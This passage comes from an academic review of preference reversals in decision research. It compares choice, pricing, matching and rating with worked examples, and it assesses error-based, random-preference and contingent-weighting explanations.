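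These cycles have other possible explanations. Humphrey, an economist who also studied them, notes that two of the experimenters later drew attention to framing effects and event-splitting. Event-splitting means that a prize gets more weight when a display divides its probability into separate entries. In a sample display from the 1991 experiment, the H bet's £8 prize appeared in two columns, each with a 30% chance, while the L bet's £18 appeared in one. If a display that paired the H bet with a sure sum showed the £8 only once, the H bet would look worse there. This could produce a cycle in the predicted direction even without regret.

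Loomes and Pogrebna point out that ordinary variability in people's choices can also make one direction of cycle more common when the sure sum is fixed beforehand. In their first experiment, they therefore used nine sure sums, from £4 to £12, and offered each one four times against each bet. The H bet was a 70% chance of £15, and the L bet was a 30% chance of £40.

This made 36 choices between each bet and money. The researchers used the number of times a person took each bet to estimate the sum at which she would be equally likely to take the bet or the cash. Sixteen choices of the bet corresponded to £7.50, and every further choice added 25p. They then compared the two estimates with her eight direct choices between the bets. Participants never stated prices, so any conflict would have to come from choice itself.

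Direct choices and choices against money mostly agreed. The 101 participants took the H bet in about 83% of the direct choices, and the median estimated value was a little over £9 for the H bet and £7 for the L bet. Only 10 people usually chose one bet but valued the other more highly in their choices against money.

When Loomes and Pogrebna instead had the same people state values under a standard payment device, many standard reversals appeared. This broadly supports the 1990 diagnosis, except that stated values were too high relative to choices for all the bets, whereas the earlier study had found some H bets underpriced.

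Their first experiment used only one pair of bets, so it can't show that cycles are rare everywhere, and the 1991 results suggest that some people do choose in cycles. But cycles seem unable to explain most reversals. Cubitt, Munro and Starmer (2004), in *Testing explanations of preference reversal*, controlled more tightly for the economic explanations and reached a similar conclusion. The pattern of reversals they found was inconsistent with all of the best-known explanations economists had proposed, and with the assumption that preferences do not depend on context.

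For most people, then, one value per bet describes choices reasonably well, as long as nobody asks for a price.

### Choosing a programme and matching its cost

Pricing might be a special case because people answer in dollars and may bring bargaining habits to the task. In matching, people also give a number, but they see both options at once, as they do when choosing. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (2012), in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, a reprint of their 1988 paper, give the example of a person who states what chance of winning $750 would appeal to her as much as a 10% chance of winning $2,500.

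One of their problems concerned two programmes for reducing deaths in traffic accidents. Under the first, 500 people a year would die, at a cost of $55 million. Under the second, 570 would die, at a cost of $12 million. When people chose between the programmes, about two thirds took the first, the more expensive one that saves more lives.

In the matching version, people instead filled in a missing number to make the two programmes equally attractive. Someone who wrote $40 million as the cost of the first programme, for example, must prefer the second when the first costs $55 million, its actual cost. Only 4% of the matching responses favoured the first programme.

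The first programme costs an extra $43 million and prevents 70 more deaths, or about $614,000 per death prevented. Roughly two people in three consider that worth paying if we go by the choices, but hardly anyone does if we go by the matching responses.

An offset, such as a general tendency to write low numbers, could change the preference implied by matching, because the researcher compares one response with a fixed figure, here $55 million. With prices, she compares two responses, so a constant added to both cancels out.

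But moving the blank from one programme's cost to the other's would test for such a tendency. A number that is too low makes the person seem to prefer the programme whose cost was given, so an offset can't favour the cheaper programme in both versions. If a preference for the cheaper programme persisted in both, it would have to come from how people trade money against lives when they match.

### Rating and pricing the same 36 bets

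The conflict also appears when neither response mode is choice. In the first experiment by Mellers and colleagues, students rated a .94 chance of $3 above a .05 chance of $56.70 but priced it lower. These two bets came from a much larger design.

The researchers combined six probabilities of winning (.05, .09, .17, .29, .52 and .94) with six prizes ($3.00, $5.40, $9.70, $17.50, $31.50 and $56.70) to make 36 bets. Each step up multiplies the probability or the prize by roughly 1.8, so moving one step up in probability and one step down in prize leaves the expected value almost unchanged. Many pairs of bets are therefore closely matched in expected value. Each bet appeared as a circle divided into a black region for winning and a grey one for getting nothing.

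Before they started, the raters saw the best and worst of the 36 bets and were told to rate the others relative to these. About 40 students were in each of four groups, one for each combination of response mode (rating or buying price) and context (other bets mostly poor or mostly rich).

Some pairs in such a design are uninformative because one bet has both the higher probability and the larger prize. In 225 pairs, one bet has the higher probability and the other has the larger prize. The expected values match in 55 of these and differ in the other 170.

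The researchers call a reversal "expected" if the bet with the higher probability gets the higher mean rating while the bet with the larger prize gets the higher mean price. The opposite pattern is "unexpected".

| Pairs of bets | Reversal | Other bets mostly poor | Other bets mostly rich |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 with matching expected values | Expected | 41% | 55% |
| | Unexpected | 2% | 9% |
| 170 with different expected values | Expected | 13% | 14% |
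| | Unexpected | 2% | 1% |

The matched pairs produce far more reversals, which is unsurprising because a small shift can change the order of two bets that are close in value. The unmatched pairs are harder to dismiss as near-ties, because their expected values differ by $0.21 to $26.66. Expected reversals still outnumber unexpected ones by a wide margin in both contexts.

These percentages compare mean responses from different people. No student both rated and priced the bets, so the experiment could not show a reversal in any individual. The researchers note that experiments in which the same people use both modes give consistent results, and their own counts of individuals also agree.

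They compared the .94 chance of $3 with a .17 chance of $56.70, which has more than three times the expected value. Of the raters, 54% found the near-certain $3 more attractive and 35% preferred the other bet. Of the pricers, 10% priced the near-certain $3 higher and 89% priced the other bet higher.

Each count depends only on how a student ordered the two bets, so applying an increasing transform to the responses would not change it, even if the transform differed for every student and response mode. If the raters and pricers were otherwise alike, at least 44% of such students would rate the near-certain $3 higher but not price it higher.

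## What random error and averaging can and cannot explain

Average prices can suggest a preference reversal when nobody has reversed, and counting the people who reverse avoids this mistake. Suppose two people price the H bet at $3 and the L bet at $2, a third prices them at $2 and $10, and each chooses the bet she priced higher. The mean price is $2.67 for the H bet and $4.67 for the L bet, although two of the three choose the H bet and nobody has reversed.

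One person's extreme price has little effect on a group median, but medians can still mislead. If three people price the H bet at $1, $3 and $5, and the L bet at $2, $4 and $0 respectively, the H bet has the higher median price even though two of the three price the L bet higher. Comparing each person's choice with her own prices avoids this problem. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman did this in 1990 and found 45% standard and 4% nonstandard reversals.

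That leaves noise within each person, which by premise 4 does not change her typical response. Anyone who wants to keep a single latent value per bet could reject premise 4 instead.

### One error rate for each response mode

Lichtenstein and Slovic considered this defence in 1971. In their model, a share $q$ of people truly prefer the H bet. Whichever bet a person prefers, she chooses the wrong one with probability $r$ and prices the wrong one higher with probability $s$. She can end up choosing the H bet in two ways: she prefers it and chooses correctly, or she prefers the L bet and makes a mistake. So

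$$P(\text{choose H}) = q(1-r) + (1-q)r.$$

Subtracting one half and factoring gives

$$P(\text{choose H}) - \tfrac12 = (q-\tfrac12)(1-2r),$$

and the same steps for prices give

$$P(\text{price H higher}) - \tfrac12 = (q-\tfrac12)(1-2s).$$

If both error rates are below one half, the two left-hand sides have the same sign, because such errors can shrink a majority but can't turn it into a minority. In the 1990 data the left-hand sides were +0.24 and −0.16, so one of the error rates would have to exceed one half. Inattention can't explain that, because someone who answers without looking is wrong only half the time.

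The model fails because most people choose the H bet *and* most people price the L bet higher. A surplus of standard reversals over nonstandard ones would not be enough to refute it. If everyone preferred the H bet, chose without error and priced at random, half of the answers would be standard reversals and none would be nonstandard.

Braga, in *Is Preference Reversal Just Stochastic Variation?*, points out that Lichtenstein and Slovic's test of the model was unsatisfactory. Solving their equations for $q$ gave complex numbers, because the data from their three experiments implied values of $q(1-q)$ between 0.27 and 0.315, and $q(1-q)$ cannot exceed 0.25 for any share $q$. They used $q = 0.5$ as an approximation, which implies equal numbers of standard and nonstandard reversals whatever the error rates are, and then rejected that prediction.

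Braga instead searched for the values of $q$, $r$ and $s$ that made the 1971 answers most likely, with $r$ capped at one half. In the best fit for the first experiment, only 12% of people truly prefer the H bet. Everyone prices the bets without mistakes but chooses the wrong bet 46% of the time, as if they tossed a coin for about 92% of their choices. Even with the best fits, a test that favoured the model rejected it for all three experiments.

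### Errors that favour one bet

The algebra assumes that people make mistakes equally often whichever bet they prefer. Without that assumption, errors can nearly reproduce the 1990 data:

| True preference | Share of people | Choose the wrong bet | Price the wrong bet higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| H bet | 50% | 0% | 32% |
| L bet | 50% | 48% | 0% |

Everyone in the first row and 48% of those in the second choose the H bet, which makes 74% overall. Only 68% of the first row and nobody in the second price it higher, which makes 34% overall. This produces 40% standard reversals and no nonstandard ones. Choice error rates of 8% in the first row and 56% in the second, with pricing error rates of 38% and 6%, do better still, producing 44% standard reversals and 4% nonstandard ones.

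But with these error rates, nearly all the errors people make when choosing favour the H bet, and nearly all those they make when pricing favour the L bet. This pattern is an option-by-mode interaction, even if it is labelled noise. A modeller who adopts these rates describes the reversals accurately but still has to explain why the errors favour different bets in the two modes.

Loomes and Pogrebna describe a decent explanation for pricing, suggested by MacCrimmon and Smith in 1986: a person who is unsure what a bet is worth can name any sum up to its prize without being obviously wrong. The L bet has the larger prize, so there is more room to overprice it.

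Braga works out how large this effect could be for a 97% chance of £8 and a 31% chance of £32. A careless person might name any sum between zero and the prize with equal probability. If she does this for both bets, she prices the L bet higher 87.5% of the time. Her prices therefore rank the bets wrongly 87.5% of the time if she prefers the H bet, but 12.5% of the time if she prefers the L bet.

This kind of carelessness can explain a surprising amount. In one hypothetical example, 74% of people prefer the H bet, valuing it at £7 and the L bet at £5. The other 26% value the H bet at £7 and the L bet at £9, and nobody makes a mistake when choosing. If half of all prices are careless, people price the H bet higher in 34% of cases, with 42% standard reversals and 2% nonstandard ones. These figures are close to the 1990 results, although the example assumes no bias in choosing and only one kind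 of carelessness, which affects both bets.

This explanation is weak because it requires so much carelessness that half of the prices would be meaningless. Braga considers it extreme to assume that lapses produce prices spread evenly from zero to the prize, and expects most errors to be smaller and to fall more evenly on both sides of the true value.

#### Means, medians and single answers

Repeated pricing can test whether skewed errors are responsible if the researcher summarises each person's prices correctly. Suppose the logarithm of a person's price is normally distributed, with a mean of 1.10 and a standard deviation of 0.2 for the H bet, and a mean of 1.00 and a standard deviation of 0.9 for the L bet. Her median prices are about $3.00 for the H bet and $2.72 for the L bet. Her mean prices are about $3.06 and $4.08, because she occasionally names a very high price for the L bet. The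 L bet therefore has the higher mean price, although she prices it higher only about 46% of the time.

In this example, the skew reverses the means but not the medians, and counting how often she prices each bet higher also gives the right order. With other errors, such a count can give the wrong order. If she prices the H bet at $3 on 60% of occasions and $1 on the rest, and the L bet at $2 on 60% of occasions and $10 on the rest, she prices the L bet higher 64% of the time, even though her median prices are still $3 for the H bet and $2 for the L bet.

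The people in the 1990 study priced each bet once, so we can't rule out errors of this kind from their answers alone. A researcher can rule them out much more reliably by asking each person several times and using each person's median answer.

### When the preference itself varies

Another approach does without mistakes. In the random preference theory that Loomes and Sugden proposed in 1995, a person has several preference orderings and draws one of them at random each time she answers. Braga extended the theory from choices to prices. In one of the examples, a person has three orderings, each with a probability of one third:

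| Ordering | Value of the H bet | Value of the L bet |
|---|---|---|
| First | £3 | £2 |
| Second | £5 | £4 |
| Third | £1 | £6 |

She chooses the H bet whenever she draws the first or second ordering, which is two thirds of the time. When she prices the bets, however, she makes a separate draw for each, and only three of the nine equally likely pairs of prices put the H bet higher. She therefore typically chooses the H bet but prices the L bet higher. Even her median prices, £3 for the H bet and £4 for the L bet, conflict with her usual choice.

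The error-rate algebra doesn't apply to a person who has no fixed true preference. Each of her preference orderings gives each bet one value, which she reports honestly in both response modes, but the values change between questions because her ordering does.

Let $g$ be the probability that a person chooses the H bet and $h$ the probability that she prices it higher. Braga proves that if each ordering obeys expected utility theory, then

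$$\frac{g^2}{2} < h < 1-\frac{(1-g)^2}{2}.$$

For someone who chooses the H bet 74% of the time, $h$ can be as low as about 27%, so the 34% in the 1990 data is within the limits.

Only very odd preferences come near the limits, though. Few people would value a nearly safe bet at £1, £3 and £5 equally often. Braga therefore simulated a more ordinary kind of variation, in which the utility of winning $y$ is $y^a$ and a person draws the exponent $a$ from a truncated normal distribution. For pairs of bets like those in the best-known experiments, the gap between $g$ and $h$ was always below 20 percentage points, compared with 40 in the 1990 data. It was below 10 when $g$ was under 75%.

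Braga tested the model on five data sets from 1971, 1979 and 1990. With few restrictions on people's preferences, the tests did not reject it. But when Braga required the average $h$ to be at least 78% of the average $g$, which seemed sensible given the simulations, the tests rejected it at the 1% level for all five data sets. Braga concludes that there is no evidence that random expected utility explains preference reversals, but does not call the model refuted, because economists have no agreed theory of which distributions of preferences are reasonable.

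#### Asymmetries that noise does produce

The same analysis shows that a popular way of measuring reversals can mislead. If everyone chooses the H bet 20% of the time and, independently, prices it higher 20% of the time, standard and nonstandard reversals each make up 16% of the answers. Yet prices contradict 80% of H choices and only 20% of L choices, which looks like a strong preference reversal effect.

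Grether and Plott found that prices contradicted a larger share of H bet choices with real money than with a flat fee. But Braga notes that standard reversals fell slightly with real money as a share of all answers. Their experiment is therefore not evidence that incentives make reversals more common.

Noise can also create lopsided cycles in choices. In Loomes and Pogrebna's example, a person is equally likely to choose either bet, and the same sure sum would make her indifferent to each. When she chooses between a somewhat larger sum and each bet separately, she takes the L bet 27% of the time but the H bet only 7% of the time, because her choices about the L bet are more variable.

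The chance that she chooses the L bet over the money, the money over the H bet, and the H bet over the L bet is 0.27 × 0.93 × 0.5, or about 12.6%. The chance of the opposite cycle is about 2.6%. The first cycle is almost five times as common as the second, although her underlying preferences are transitive. The cycles that Loomes, Starmer and Sugden reported in 1991 had nearly the same ratio. These probabilities are illustrative, but they show that a ratio of that size doesn't require regret or any other source of intransitive preferences.

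### Reversals after repeated auctions

In one experiment, simple random errors were enough to explain the reversals. Braga reports data from a 2001 study with the economist Chris Starmer, in which people offered each bet for sale in five successive auctions and then chose between the bets. In one treatment, the second-lowest asking price set the market price, so only one person in each group sold. In the other, the second-highest asking price set it, so all but two sold.

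By the fifth auction, the first treatment produced 16 standard reversals, 15 nonstandard ones and 56 consistent answers. The error model fits these numbers perfectly, with about 65% of people preferring the H bet and error rates of 21% and 25%, so no difference between choosing and pricing is needed to explain them.

The second treatment produced 30 standard reversals, 7 nonstandard ones and 49 consistent answers. The model can fit these counts only if about 86% of the choices are random. The data reject the model if at most two thirds of choices can be random, which is still a generous limit.

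Both groups had the same number of auctions, so repetition alone did not remove the asymmetry. It mattered which asking price set the market price. People may have lowered their asking prices towards a low market price, in which case the auctions made their prices agree with their choices without making the prices more accurate.

### Stating a probability instead of a price

If noise causes reversals, changing the units of the answer shouldn't matter much. Collins and James (2015), in *Response mode and stochastic choice together explain preference reversals*, tested this with 60 people who made 90 decisions each. Sometimes a participant stated a selling price for a bet, as in the usual method. At other times she received a sum of money and stated what chance of winning a given prize would be worth as much to her as that sum. A random draw determined whether she traded, under the same kind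 of rule as for selling prices.

The second procedure can reveal reversals too. If a person says a 50% chance of $40 is worth $15 to her and a 90% chance of $12 is worth $10, she should choose the first bet over the second.

To work out how many reversals noise would produce, Collins and James used a model by the economist Pavlo Blavatskyy. It compares two bets with the best bet that is no better than either of them. For a 70% chance of $12 and a 25% chance of $40, this baseline is a 25% chance of $12. If $a$ and $b$ are the amounts of expected utility by which the H bet and the L bet exceed the baseline, then

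$$P(\text{choose H}) = \frac{a^\alpha}{a^\alpha+b^\alpha},$$

where $\alpha$ is a noise parameter, and lower values mean more random choices. For someone who cares only about expected dollars, $a$ is 0.45 × 12 = 5.4 and $b$ is 0.25 × 28 = 7. She chooses the H bet 44% of the time when $\alpha$ is 1 and 21% of the time when $\alpha$ is 5. In pricing, the model treats her as comparing the bet with every possible sure sum in this way, which gives a distribution of prices from which she draws one.

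Collins and James fitted two numbers for each person, $\alpha$ and a degree of risk aversion, using all of her answers. They then compared the reversals people made with those the fitted model predicts:

| Answers compared with choices | Reversals | Observed | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling prices | Standard | 45.0% | 20.6% |
| | Nonstandard | 2.7% | 20.3% |
| Probabilities | Standard | 17.0% | 22.9% |
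| | Nonstandard | 10.3% | 9.6% |

For selling prices, the model predicts a total reversal rate of 41%, fairly close to the observed 48%, but it splits the reversals evenly between the two directions. It does much better for probabilities. The imbalance in the last two rows has little to do with preferences, because four of the five pairs of bets could produce only standard reversals and the fifth only nonstandard ones. Collins and James conclude that noise accounts for the reversals that remain when people state probabilities, and that asking for a price adds a further cause that the noise model leaves out.

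People who stated probabilities had fewer reversals between their answers and their choices, but they did not answer more carefully. Their answers were less coherent, because they more often treated a bet as better than another with the same prize and a higher chance of winning it.

The estimates for individuals are also hard to reconcile with a single-value model with noise. In such a model, a person's risk aversion should be the same in every response mode, though the noise may differ. Collins and James found no significant correlation among estimates of risk aversion from prices, probabilities and choices. The estimates of the noise parameter, however, were significantly correlated across the three modes, with rank correlations between 0.35 and 0.64.

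### Asking the same person many times

Loomes and Pogrebna ran the test needed when errors are skewed. In their second experiment, 184 people considered an 80% chance of £12 (the H bet) and a 25% chance of £50 (the L bet). Each person made the same kinds of repeated choices as in the first experiment, including eight between these two bets. They also stated a value for each bet on four occasions.

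The researchers made the valuation task as similar to choosing as they could, and never mentioned buying, selling or a price. Participants moved a slider, which always started at zero, until they preferred the bet to one amount but preferred an amount 10p higher to the bet.

People chose the H bet about 80% of the time. When the researchers inferred the values of the bets from choices against money, only 13 of the 184 people had values that conflicted with their usual choice between the bets, 12 of them in the standard direction. When the researchers instead used the median of each person's four stated values, 117 made a standard reversal and one made a nonstandard reversal.

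Of those 117 people, 102 had chosen the H bet all eight times. Of these 102, 85 had a median value for the L bet above £12, the most the H bet could pay. An occasional lapse can't explain why someone values the L bet at more than £12 but turns it down all eight times for a chance at £12.

The stated values also varied too little to fit the carelessness explanation. If a person valued the L bet at £6 but gave a random sum between zero and £50 half the time, her answers would have a standard deviation of about £14. The median standard deviation in the experiment was £2.89 for the L bet and 58p for the H bet.

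The results also count against explaining reversals by varying preferences. In random preference theory, a person's median value for a bet is both the sure sum she takes over it half the time and her median stated value, so the two should be close. They were close for the H bet, averaging £8.18 from choices and £8.87 from stated values, but for the L bet the averages were £6.55 and £18.32. The sure sums went no higher than £11, so the values inferred from choices are too low for anyone who would have turned down more than that. This can't account for much of the gap, since people took £11 over the L bet in about 85% of the choices between them.

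Johnson and Busemeyer proposed another account in 2005, which combines noise with a starting point. In it, a person prices a bet by mentally comparing it with a series of sure sums until she reaches one where she can hardly tell which she prefers. In their example she starts halfway between the bet's two payoffs. That would be £25 for the L bet and £6 for the H bet, so she would tend to price the L bet too high and the H bet too low. The stated values for the H bet were actually slightly too high, but Loomes and Pogrebna note that a search that started from the prize and moved down could explain this.

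This account treats pricing as a series of ordinary choices, which creates a harder problem for it. The people who value the L bet most when they choose should also state the highest values for it, but the rank correlation was only 0.17. The rank correlation between stated values for this L bet and for another one, a 30% chance of £40, was 0.92. The difference between people's stated values for the L and H bets in one pair had a correlation of 0.89 with the same difference in the other pair, but only 0.005 with the difference inferred from their choices.

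## Letting each response mode weight or combine attributes differently

Loomes and Pogrebna's results suggest that each response mode produces its own fairly stable ranking, which is a reason to give up premise 1, the single shared value. A model can do this by letting the weights on probability and payoff differ between response modes, or by keeping each attribute's scale fixed and letting the rule for combining the attributes differ between modes.

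### One exponent for choosing and another for pricing

Tversky, Sattath and Slovic proposed a change of weights, which they called contingent weighting, in 1988. In the version that psychologists apply to simple gambles, a person who is choosing ranks a bet with probability $P$ of winning $X$ by

$$\log P + \alpha \log X,$$

and a person who is pricing ranks it by

$$\log P + \beta \log X.$$

These are the logarithms of $PX^\alpha$ and $PX^\beta$, so each mode on its own looks like expected utility theory with a power function for money. A larger exponent gives the prize more weight relative to the probability. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are equal, this is a single-value model and cannot produce a reversal.

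Take the 28/36 chance of $10 and the 3/36 chance of $100. A person chooses the H bet if

$$\log\tfrac{28}{36} + \alpha\log 10 > \log\tfrac{3}{36} + \alpha\log 100,$$

which simplifies to

$$\alpha < \frac{\log(28/3)}{\log 10} \approx 0.970.$$

The same steps show that she prices the L bet higher if $\beta$ is above 0.970. Someone with $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = 1$ therefore makes a standard reversal. One extra parameter is enough to produce the reversal because it acts before probability and payoff are combined into a single number.

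Every pair of bets has a threshold of this kind,

$$R = \frac{\log(P_H/P_L)}{\log(X_L/X_H)}.$$

A standard reversal requires $\alpha < R < \beta$, and a nonstandard one requires $\beta < R < \alpha$. If a person's $\beta$ exceeds her $\alpha$, no pair can meet the second condition, so all her reversals between H and L bets must be standard. The model also implies that if she chooses the H bet in a pair with a threshold of 0.7, she must choose it in every pair with a higher threshold.

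The exponents also determine how far each price departs from the sure sum that a person finds just as good when choosing. A sure sum is a bet with probability 1, so the sum $Y$ that matches a bet satisfies $\log Y = \log X + (\log P)/\alpha$ in choice. Replacing $\alpha$ with $\beta$ gives the price. Subtracting one from the other leaves

$$\log\frac{Y_{\text{price}}}{Y_{\text{choice}}} = \left(\frac{1}{\alpha}-\frac{1}{\beta}\right)(-\log P).$$

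The gap is small when $P$ is near 1 and large when $P$ is small. With $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = 1$, the H bet is worth $7.30 in choice and $7.78 in pricing, about 6% more. The L bet is worth $4.48 in choice and $8.33 in pricing, about 86% more.

Slovic, Griffin and Tversky point out in *Compatibility Effects in Judgment and Choice* that this matches the main finding of the 1990 diagnostic, that people overprice the L bet. They accept that it doesn't explain why some people underpriced the H bet or why a few chose intransitively. Loomes and Pogrebna's later results fit the model better here, since their participants overpriced every bet.

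For each of the 179 people in the 1990 study, the researchers estimated both exponents from the 18 pairs of bets. Each choice implies that $\alpha$ lies above or below that pair's threshold. They picked the $\alpha$ that minimized the sum of squared distances from the thresholds it violated. They estimated $\beta$ the same way, using only which bet in each pair had the higher price. For 87% of people, $\beta$ exceeded $\alpha$.

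No increasing transform of the prices would change this result, but it isn't independent evidence for contingent weighting. People who make far more standard than nonstandard reversals will nearly always get a higher $\beta$, whatever caused the reversals. Better evidence has to come from predictions about when the weights will change, or from patterns that a change of weights cannot produce.

### What a change of weights forbids

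Tversky, Sattath and Slovic placed contingent weighting at the bottom of a hierarchy of models, with more permissive ones above it. The most permissive is the general contingent trade-off model. Write $p$ for a probability and $x$ for a prize. In mode $i$, a person ranks bets by

$$U_i\big(F_i(p),\,G_i(x)\big),$$

where all three functions are increasing and may differ between modes. This rules out a reversal between two bets when one of them has both the better chance and the bigger prize. It allows any reversal between an H bet and an L bet.

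The proportional model adds a restriction on the rate at which a person would give up money for a better chance. The rate may be higher in choice than in pricing, but it has to be higher by the same factor for every bet. The additive model instead restricts the form of $U_i$ to a sum, $F_i(p) + G_i(x)$, and lets each mode keep its own $F_i$ and $G_i$. Contingent weighting satisfies both restrictions:

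$$a_i F(p) + b_i G(x).$$

Here $F$ and $G$ are the same in every mode, and only the weights $a_i$ and $b_i$ differ.

To see why the two restrictions together leave only the weights free, compare two modes, 1 and 2. In an additive model, the trade-off rate in mode $i$ is the slope of $F_i$ at $p$ divided by the slope of $G_i$ at $x$. The ratio of the two modes' rates is therefore

$$\frac{F_1'(p)/F_2'(p)}{G_1'(x)/G_2'(x)}.$$

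The numerator depends only on $p$ and the denominator only on $x$. If the ratio is the same for every bet, the numerator and denominator must each be constant. $F_1$ is then a scaled copy of $F_2$, plus a constant that doesn't affect the ranking, and $G_1$ is a scaled copy of $G_2$.

Stretching a scale cannot change which of two steps along it is longer. Contingent weighting therefore requires the interlocking condition: if the step from $p$ to $q$ is a bigger improvement than the step from $r$ to $s$ in one mode, it must be bigger in the other mode too. In symbols,

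$$F_1(q)-F_1(p) > F_1(s)-F_1(r) \iff F_2(q)-F_2(p) > F_2(s)-F_2(r),$$

and the same goes for steps in the prize.

Nobody observes $F$ or $G$ directly, but a person's rankings can reveal which of two probability steps is worth more to her. Suppose she ranks a 40% chance of $5 above a 20% chance of $10, and a 60% chance of $10 above an 80% chance of $5. The first ranking shows that the step from 20% to 40% is worth more to her than the step from $5 to $10. The second shows that the step from $5 to $10 is worth more than the step from 60% to 80%. The step from 20% to 40% is therefore worth more than the step from 60% to 80%. Under this model, another response mode may give money a different weight, but its rankings cannot imply the opposite order for the two probability steps.

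### Why prizes might count for more in a price

The model does not explain why $\beta$ should exceed $\alpha$. Tversky and Slovic proposed scale compatibility, the hypothesis that an attribute gets more weight when it resembles the response. Prizes and prices are both in dollars, so prizes should count for more in pricing than in choosing. Slovic and colleagues suggest two reasons for this extra weight. Translating an attribute into other units takes effort and introduces error, which may reduce the attribute's influence. The units of the answer may also draw attention to attributes in the same units.

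The first test of the idea used predictions, which don't require anyone to construct preferences. Seventy-seven students saw the 1986 market value, in dollars, and the 1987 profit rank of each of twelve American companies. Half of the students predicted each company's 1987 market value in dollars, and the other half predicted its rank by market value. Both groups were predicting the same thing, so they should have put the companies in the same order.

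In 21 pairs, one company had the higher past dollar value and the other had the better profit rank. Students who predicted dollars favoured the company with the higher value 72% of the time, compared with 39% for those who predicted ranks. The order again changed with the question, so converting dollars to ranks can't fully explain the difference.

People might weight attributes differently by anchoring on the number already in the units of their answer, as Lichtenstein and Slovic had suggested for prices. A second experiment tested this by having people predict either a student's grade or class rank in a history course. When people gave numbers, they favoured the student with the better past grade 58% of the time if they predicted grades and 42% of the time if they predicted ranks. When other people only picked which of two students would do better, the figures were 56% and 49%. The effect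 was smaller without a number to adjust, but it remained, so anchoring probably explains part of it.

For bets, the hypothesis implies that reversals should be rarer when the prizes aren't money. Slovic and colleagues gave 248 students six pairs of bets and had them choose between the bets in each pair and price each bet. Three pairs had money prizes, and the other three had prizes such as cinema passes, a dinner for two, or a week in Hawaii.

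| Prizes | Chose the H bet | Priced the H bet higher | Standard reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 63% | 33% | 41% |
| Other prizes | 66% | 54% | 24% |

The choices were almost the same, but the prices differed, which is where compatibility should matter. The researchers didn't expect reversals to vanish, because people can put a dollar value on a trip to Hawaii. There were only three pairs of each kind, so some other difference between the prizes may have contributed. This is still a better test than the estimates of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, because the result could easily have gone the other way.

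The hypothesis also implies that reversals don't require risk. In another experiment, 169 students considered pairs of delayed payments, such as $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years. They chose the earlier payment 74% of the time but priced it higher only 25% of the time. In 52% of the answers, they made the standard reversal, choosing the earlier payment but pricing the later one higher. They did the opposite in 3%.

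A follow-up experiment tested whether payoffs get more weight in pricing because people price each option with nothing to compare it with. In it, 184 new students rated each payment from 0 to 20 instead of pricing it. They also rated the options one at a time, but they rated the earlier payment higher 76% of the time and chose it 75% of the time. Only 11% of the answers were reversals.

Schkade and Johnson (1988) measured attention directly, using a computer that displayed one component of a bet at a time and recorded how long people looked at it. People spent a larger share of their time on payoffs when pricing than when choosing. This difference was especially large when their preferences reversed, and it disappeared when their answers were consistent.

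Slovic and colleagues admit that there is no independent way to measure how compatible an attribute is with a response. They argue that the idea is still testable when an experimenter can vary compatibility and most people would agree on which version has more of it. That seems fair for dollars and cinema passes, but less clearly so for a rating scale, which they suggest resembles probability because both have fixed ends.

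### Matching on a probability or on a payoff

Matching is a cleaner manipulation, because the researcher can ask for either attribute in the same pair of bets. Suppose the H bet is a 33/36 chance of $50 and the L bet is an 18/36 chance of $125. The researcher can blank out the 18/36 and ask what chance of $125 would be as good as the H bet, or blank out a payoff instead. As with the traffic programmes, the answer shows which of the original bets a person prefers, and the attribute she fills in should get extra weight.

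In the fifth study by Slovic and colleagues, 200 people chose between the bets in each of 12 pairs and priced every bet. Each person also matched either probabilities or payoffs.

| Response mode | Responses favouring the H bet | Attribute that compatibility favours | Attribute that prominence favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing | 76% | Neither | Probability |
| Matching a probability | 73% | Probability | Neither |
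| Matching a payoff | 49% | Payoff | Neither |
| Pricing | 37% | Payoff | Neither |

(The 37% is the researchers' overall figure, though their results for the 12 separate pairs average about 43%.)

Compatibility predicts the drop from 73% to 49%, but not the figure for choice. Because choosing involves no units, that figure should fall between those for the two kinds of matching, but it was level with the one for probability matching.

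To explain this, the researchers added the prominence effect, which Tversky, Sattath and Slovic reported in 1988. People give the more important attribute more weight when choosing than when matching, as they did with saving lives in the 1988 study's traffic problem. The researchers applied this effect to bets only after seeing the data. They had seen no reason to assume that people consider probability more important than money, but say these results made them reconsider. They cite some independent support from people's ratings of bets, which probability also dominates.

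Fischer and Hawkins (1988) used the term strategy compatibility for their explanation of why choosing favours the more important attribute. Choice is a qualitative task, since people only have to say which option is better, and it encourages a qualitative strategy, such as taking the option that is better on the most important attribute. In matching, people have to give a quantity, which encourages them to weigh one attribute against the other. Strategy compatibility concerns the kind of thinking a task encourages, whereas scale compatibility concerns the units of the answer. The two can operate together, with strategy compatibility raising the weight of probability in choices between bets and scale compatibility raising the weight of the prize in pricing. Both effects make standard reversals more likely.

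The delayed payments fit this account less well. A rating is a number, like a matching response, so under strategy compatibility ratings should differ from choices if people thought either the delay or the sum clearly more important. Ratings and choices didn't differ, perhaps because neither attribute was prominent, but there is no separate evidence for that.

The matching experiment also poses a problem for the simple version of contingent weighting. Half of the pairs had the same probabilities as the others but payoffs about 25 times as large. Multiplying both prizes by the same number leaves the threshold $R$ unchanged, so the answers should not have shifted. But the share of choices for the H bet rose from 71% to 80%, and the share of prices that favoured it rose from 29% to 56%.

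The model could absorb this by replacing $\log X$ with another shared scale, on which doubling a large prize matters less than doubling a small one. But then the matching responses should also have moved towards the H bet, and the share favouring it barely changed, going from 72% to 74% for probabilities and from 50% to 48% for payoffs.

### Adding for a rating and multiplying for a price

Mellers and colleagues proposed a different way to give up the shared value. In their change-of-process theory, a probability has the same subjective counterpart $s$ in every mode, and a prize has the same utility $u$. What changes is the rule for combining them. People who rate the attractiveness of a bet add the two, and people who price it multiply them:

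$$\text{rating} = J(c\,s + u), \qquad \text{price} = J^*(s\,u).$$

$J$ and $J^*$ are increasing link functions, and the constant $c$ puts subjective probability on the same footing as utility.

The researchers estimated the scales from the mean ratings and buying prices of their 36 bets. The estimates are enough to work out an example, with $c$ equal to 20.86:

| | .94 chance of $3 | .05 chance of $56.70 |
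|---|---|---|
| Subjective probability $s$ | .94 | .19 |
| Utility $u$ | 1.54 | 11.67 |
| Sum, $20.86s + u$ | 21.1 | 15.6 |
| Product, $s \times u$ | 1.45 | 2.22 |

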